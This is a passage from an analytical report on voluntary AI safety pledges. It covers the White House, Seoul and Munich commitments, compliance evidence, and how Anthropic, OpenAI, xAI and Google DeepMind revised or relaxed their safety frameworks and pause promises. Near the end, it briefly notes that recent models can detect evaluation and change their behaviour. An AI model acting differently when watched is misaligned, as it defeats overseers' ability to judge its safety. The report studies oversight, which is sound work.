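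A more recent count would also be harder to interpret, because a company that publishes a framework now may be obeying California's law rather than keeping a promise. The twelve frameworks all appeared before the state passed that law in September 2025.

The most precise promise made at Seoul was to publish a framework. The signatories also promised to follow their frameworks, but outsiders know much less about whether they have done so. The Future of Life Institute lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's rating rests on the company's own answer to a survey. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the twelve published frameworks, found their commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to determine whether a company had kept them.

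Even so, the precise promise has the advantage that anyone can name the companies that missed the Seoul deadline, while nobody can draw up a similar list of companies that have failed to empower their trust and safety teams. The compliance figures don't capture this difference. Ten of the sixteen original signatories (63%) published a framework, close to the 64% average for public reporting under the White House commitments.

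### What election-pledge signatories reported

The signatories of the Munich accord promised to act against deceptive AI content and, according to the Munich Security Conference, to "provide transparency" about that work. Failing to report on it is therefore harder to excuse than it would be under the White House commitments.

Three months after the announcement, CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reported that policymakers and researchers had not seen enough concrete action.

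In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, a law and democracy institute, reviewed the accord after a year. Companies could report what they had done by posting updates on the accord's website, answering an inquiry by Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, or replying to the Brennan Center itself. The Brennan Center asked companies to describe their specific efforts on each numbered commitment, then rated the replies for substance and completeness.

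The Brennan Center found that several signatories used these opportunities and provided evidence of progress, but it took their statements as truthful and did not check them against outside information. A company that described its work well could therefore outscore one that had done more. The review shows which signatories were willing to account for themselves, which matters because the pledge promised transparency, but it doesn't measure how many fake videos a platform caught or missed.

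Election results and news coverage wouldn't fill this gap. If few fake recordings spread during a campaign, the platforms may have removed them, or few people may have made any. To find out which, researchers would need to post their own test material or see what each platform detected, but the accord gave outsiders no right to platforms' data.

### Did signing change what companies did?

A company that keeps all its promises may have changed its behaviour because of the pledge, or it may have promised only what it already did or planned to do. Its score can be the same in both cases. Researchers call the second possibility selection, because the companies that sign already differ from those that don't.

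To separate them, a researcher needs to know what signatories did before they signed and what similar companies did without signing. Suppose a researcher scored both groups twice:

| | Before the pledge | After the pledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Similar companies that did not sign | 35 | 50 | +15 |

Signatories improved by 20 points after the pledge and now score 20 points more than the other companies. The other companies improved by 15 points without signing, so only 5 points can be attributed to the pledge, rather than the 20 that either figure alone would suggest. Even that assumes both groups would have improved equally without the pledge. Studies of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could make this kind of comparison because they had a public register of emissions, but AI has no such register.

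Researchers in the White House study scored each company once and scored only companies that had signed, so the study has no starting score or comparison group. They also searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. OpenAI, for example, opened its bug bounty programme in April 2023, three months before it promised to have one.

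The scores look more like a result of selection. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. The September group had only two months less to act, out of more than fifteen, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better suited the July group's existing practices. That would make sense if, as the wording suggests, the White House based many of the actions on what leading developers were already doing.

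Inflection signed in July but scored 37%, below the September average. Most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024. The other six July signers, all Frontier Model Forum members, averaged 74%. One company is weak evidence, but size and resources seem to explain the scores better than the signing date does.

AGORA's copy of the Seoul text uses the phrase "current best practices" for the eight White House promises. This also hints at selection, because companies are unlikely to use that phrase for something nobody does yet.

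The promise to publish a framework is different, because only three of the sixteen original signatories had one when they signed. Seven of the other thirteen published one by the end of February 2025, six of them (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) in the days around that month's summit. The deadline clearly affected when these six published, since companies in three countries would otherwise be unlikely to finish such a document at almost the same time. It is less clear that they would not have published without the deadline, since some might have done so later in 2025 anyway, as regulation approached.

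Magic, Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined the pledge in February 2025, provide a rough comparison group because they had spent the previous nine months developing or supporting advanced AI without having signed. Only Magic published a framework in that time, a rate of 25%. Among the 13 earlier signatories without a framework, 7 produced one, or 54%. The difference suggests that signing had an effect, but one more publisher among the four would have raised their rate to 50%. The groups also differ, because the earlier signatories included much larger companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

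The effect disappears among Chinese developers, where signers and non-signers are more alike. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, but none of them had published a framework by December 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, and neither had published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. A company's home country, with its own regulators and customs about disclosure, seems to have mattered more than its signature in whether a framework was published.

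Even this comparison covers only what companies made public. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks but hasn't released the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A developer that never signed may therefore be doing some of what the Seoul signatories promised. Another developer that never signed, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a detailed framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross, and its creators meant it as an example for other developers.

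The evidence suggests that the White House commitments mostly described what the leading companies were already doing, while the Seoul deadline led several companies to write a policy they did not have. Counting documents can't show whether those policies made anyone's models safer.

Better records would help more than more sophisticated statistics. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, for instance six months after signing, on what they did for each commitment and, in particular, whether the pledge changed their actions. A company's own account of what it would have done otherwise isn't very reliable, so a record of its practices on the day it signs would be more useful.

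Before the end of December, somebody could still record which of the six signatories to the 2026 accord already have an outside auditor, an internal team that checks safety controls and a board committee that oversees them. Microsoft and Amazon, which develop advanced models but did not sign, could serve as the comparison group. If all six signatories have auditors in January, but five of them already had auditors in September, as did Microsoft and Amazon, the accord will have changed very little.

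## Why do some pledges last while others are dropped or rewritten?

A company that promises to publish a safety framework by a deadline only has to act once. A promise to stop training a dangerous model requires no action until such a model exists, and by then the company may have a great deal to lose by stopping.

### Promises that become expensive

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best choice when someone makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the money, and people build because they can foresee this.

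A promise to pause AI development has the same weakness. Suppose a company gains 5 points in goodwill by making the promise and would later lose 8 in reputation by breaking it. If it pauses, it loses 2 points if its rivals pause too, and 20 if they race ahead.

| | Rivals pause | Rivals race ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps its promise** | Loses 2 | Loses 20 |
| **Company breaks its promise** | Loses 8 | Loses 8 |

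If the company sees only a one-in-ten chance that it will ever face this decision, the promise is worth making. It gains 5 now and expects to lose at most 0.8 later, because it can always break the promise. If it does face the decision, it already has the 5, which no longer affects the choice. The company pauses if its rivals do and breaks its promise if they don't.

The company will usually have to decide without knowing whether its rivals will pause. If the chance that they pause is *p*, its expected loss from keeping the promise is 2*p* + 20(1 − *p*), which is less than the loss of 8 from breaking it only when *p* is above two-thirds. That is hard to reach in an industry with several leaders. If each of four rivals independently has a 90% chance of pausing, all four pause only 66% of the time. When one racing rival is enough to raise the loss to 20, the company breaks its promise even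 though each rival would probably have kept its own.

This is why companies add conditions to their pledges. If a company promises to pause only when its rivals pause, it loses at most 2, provided people believe what it says about them. But every company may then wait for another to go first. The penalty for breaking a promise can also shrink. If one company breaks its promise and suffers little, the next may expect to lose 1 instead of 8 for doing the same, and would then refuse to pause even if its rivals did.

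### The 2023 commitments under a new president

President Biden followed the White House commitments with an executive order in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the largest new models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, ending the requirement after less than fifteen months. The voluntary commitments remained in place. They were the companies' own promises, so he had nothing to revoke.

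The 2023 White House commitments survived mainly on paper, since the new administration showed little interest in holding anyone to them. Within weeks of the change in administration, Anthropic removed them from the part of its website that tracked its voluntary promises. The Midas Project noticed the deletion, and TechCrunch reported it in March 2025. Anthropic then said that it remained committed to the commitments and would add a section showing where its work matched them. Nobody has shown that Anthropic stopped doing anything it had promised, and no signatory is known to have withdrawn. Still, deleting a promise makes it harder for critics to cite, and a company faces a smaller penalty for breaking a promise that fewer people remember.

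It's also unclear whether the commitments have expired. The signatories intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but didn't specify whose regulations would count. European and Californian laws now cover some of the same issues, such as reporting on severe risks, but don't require companies to build AI that helps to cure cancer. A signatory could argue either way, and the administration that convened the companies is no longer in office to settle the question.

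### How two company frameworks changed

Readers can trace the Seoul commitments over time through the signatories' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of these frameworks. It scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures, and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

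Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately ambitious, since AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that other industries built up over decades. Still, a company that copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have written much stronger frameworks using only promises that already existed. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

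xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working, which allowed it to compare versions:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February and August 2025 | Outside experts test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted publications |
| xAI | Notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The same threshold, measured against "historical rates" |
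| Google DeepMind | Three named councils review decisions | An "appropriate governance function" reviews them |
| Google DeepMind | No allowance for competitors' risks | May consider how much risk its model adds to that from competitors' models |

The changes at xAI look worse because of their timing. A draft of its framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the next month, no longer contained them. Google DeepMind's revision was more mixed, since it also added a threshold for models that could manipulate people.

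SaferAI found no clear justification for the weaker wording at either company, though it cautions that a company may have simplified its public document while improving its internal procedures. But the Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes publicly, so a company that weakens its framework without explanation arguably falls short of that promise, even if the new rule is sensible.

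### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Anthropic's biggest change, which it explained at length, was to drop its 2023 promise to pause training if safety measures fell behind. The change came in version 3 of its framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to wording quoted by PC Gamer, the original had required a pause only "implicitly".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. The second was a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety rules. The third was that a company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. The research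 organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The 20 in the worked example underlies these reasons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

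Anthropic kept its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons as an unconditional promise. It also undertook to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The stronger protections became recommendations for the whole industry, backed by three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
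- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall level of safety, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, it will try hard to do the same, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover the case that worries people most, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in that case, but it hasn't promised to.

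Anthropic's old promise was less firm than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, traces an escape clause back to 2023. At first it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Before 2026, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind.

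### OpenAI's exception and its first real test

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism because each company that relaxed its rules could give the next one grounds to do the same.

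OpenAI's clause nevertheless handles uncertainty better than Anthropic's new promises do. Both depend on how careful rivals are, which companies rarely know. When OpenAI isn't sure, its exception doesn't apply and the stricter rule stands, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply if Anthropic is unsure.

The rest of the framework was weaker. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argued that it wasn't much of a commitment because it was vague about how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. The commentary also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what to do about a model at the framework's highest danger level, Critical.

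That gap mattered sixteen months later, when OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited this finding and the Hugging Face breach to explain its two-week training pause. OpenAI had also tightened its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. According to Axios, the company said that day that it was also rewriting the framework.

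By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, it released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

OpenAI slowed down without using the exception for careless rivals. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom (*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026), OpenAI said that slowing down had hurt it competitively and that it had done so without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. However, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

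Anthropic also slowed down in November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to do so. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

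So a company can pause without having promised to. But both companies chose how long to wait, and a few weeks' delay probably cost them far less than the cost of 20 in the example. Neither case shows what either company would do if safety required it to stop for a year while a rival carried on.

### Learning or erosion?

Defenders of these revisions argue that companies are learning. Nobody had written a safety framework for frontier AI before 2023, so some of the first rules were bound to be wrong. One flaw in Anthropic's old policy, according to Williams and Freund, was that declaring a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very expensive response, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. They were rather negative about version 3 at first but became more positive, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They think it is better for a company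 to be honest about what it will do than to make a promise it won't keep.

Critics think companies give up promises as they become burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund share part of this worry because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and some may copy the weaker promises but not the risk reports that came with them.

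It can be hard to tell whether a company changed a pledge for a good reason or because the pledge was inconvenient. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months. In 2024 it completed one round three days late, and then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its public log of the policy's versions that the longer interval avoids rushed, lower-quality tests. That is a good reason, but a company that found the rule inconvenient would also give it.

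Timing helps to distinguish changes based on experience from changes made because a company would soon have to comply. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it announced that the standard was in force for a new model. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk in question. The argument may be right, but a company that had learned this from experience could have made the change long before it had to comply.

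Some revisions have made companies' duties stricter, as we would expect if companies were only learning. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. But the stricter duties mostly concern disclosure and oversight, while the duties that have been loosened concern when a company must stop. What companies would lose by stopping explains this pattern better than learning alone does.

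### Does the Seoul promise still bind Anthropic?

The Seoul promise to halt a model that can't be made safe has no exception for cases where competitors are careless. Anthropic hasn't announced that it is withdrawing, and one signatory can't amend a joint text by rewriting its own policy. On a plain reading, the promise still stands and is now stricter than Anthropic's own framework.

Anthropic may be able to avoid the conflict, because each Seoul signatory decides which risks are intolerable. Anthropic's risk reports now consider whether a model's benefits justify its risks. A very dangerous model could pass that test if competitors' models were equally dangerous, since withholding it would do little to make the world safer. Google DeepMind's allowance for competitors' risks could have the same effect. The Seoul promise would remain in force but might never be triggered.

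The clearest test of the Seoul commitments would come if Anthropic published a risk report calling the danger from the whole industry unacceptable and released its model anyway. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's new policy allows this. Critics could then quote the Seoul text against the company, but the British and South Korean governments set up no procedure for deciding who was right.

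### Would a fuller text last longer?

Research on coalition governments suggests that writing more down might help pledges last. *Stability through control?* (Krauss, 2018) found that coalition agreements make European coalition cabinets more stable. Krauss attributes this to the agreements settling disputes in advance and helping parties control one another. However, it's hard to rule out that parties put more effort into their agreements when they already trust each other and expect to govern for a full term.

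Even if coalition agreements keep governments together, the lesson for AI pledges is limited. Krauss studied how long governments last, and a government can survive for years while ignoring half of what its parties agreed. The Seoul commitments have survived in the same sense. Their text is unchanged and more companies have signed. A coalition party can also threaten to bring down the government if its partner breaks the agreement, but a rival would lose very little if Anthropic left the Seoul commitments in protest.

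Detail doesn't seem to prevent companies from revising their frameworks. Anthropic's policy scored highest in SaferAI's study, and the company has revised it seven times in under three years. Detail did make each revision easier to see, which may be its main benefit.

### Conditions, dates, monitors and laws

Conditions help a promise last by excusing a company when keeping it would be ruinous, but they work only if someone can check whether they hold. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its three scenarios applies. OpenAI has proposed shared limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that this measure is hard to compare between laboratories, InfoCom reports. Until companies can verify one another's safeguards, a promise is more valuable if it requires caution when the facts are unclear.

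Deadlines help pledges last by shortening the time in which a company's incentives can change. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have promised to move to new encryption by mid-2027, and the work will protect them whether or not their rivals do the same. But a single deadline can't sustain a duty that has no natural end, such as keeping a dangerous model off the market. Recurring deadlines suit such duties better. If Anthropic skips one of its regular risk reports, outsiders will notice within months.

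Outside monitors make promises harder to break. The Midas Project had no power over Anthropic, yet the company publicly reaffirmed the 2023 commitments after the watchdog noticed they were missing. Monitors who can read only published documents will catch a deleted page more easily than a skipped test. Anthropic has promised a yearly outside review of whether it follows its policy, but the reviewer checks procedures, not whether the models are safe. Even full access to a model may not be enough to judge its safety. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour.

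Conversion into law is the strongest of the four, because a company can't repeal a statute when its competitors speed up. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements (International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Statutes are harder to undo than executive orders, because a president can revoke an order alone, as happened to Biden's, while repealing a statute takes a majority in the legislature. The content of the law also matters. California's law, for example, leaves the thresholds to each company. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its legal duties, and it was free to remove the promise to pause from its voluntary policy less than two months after California's law took effect.
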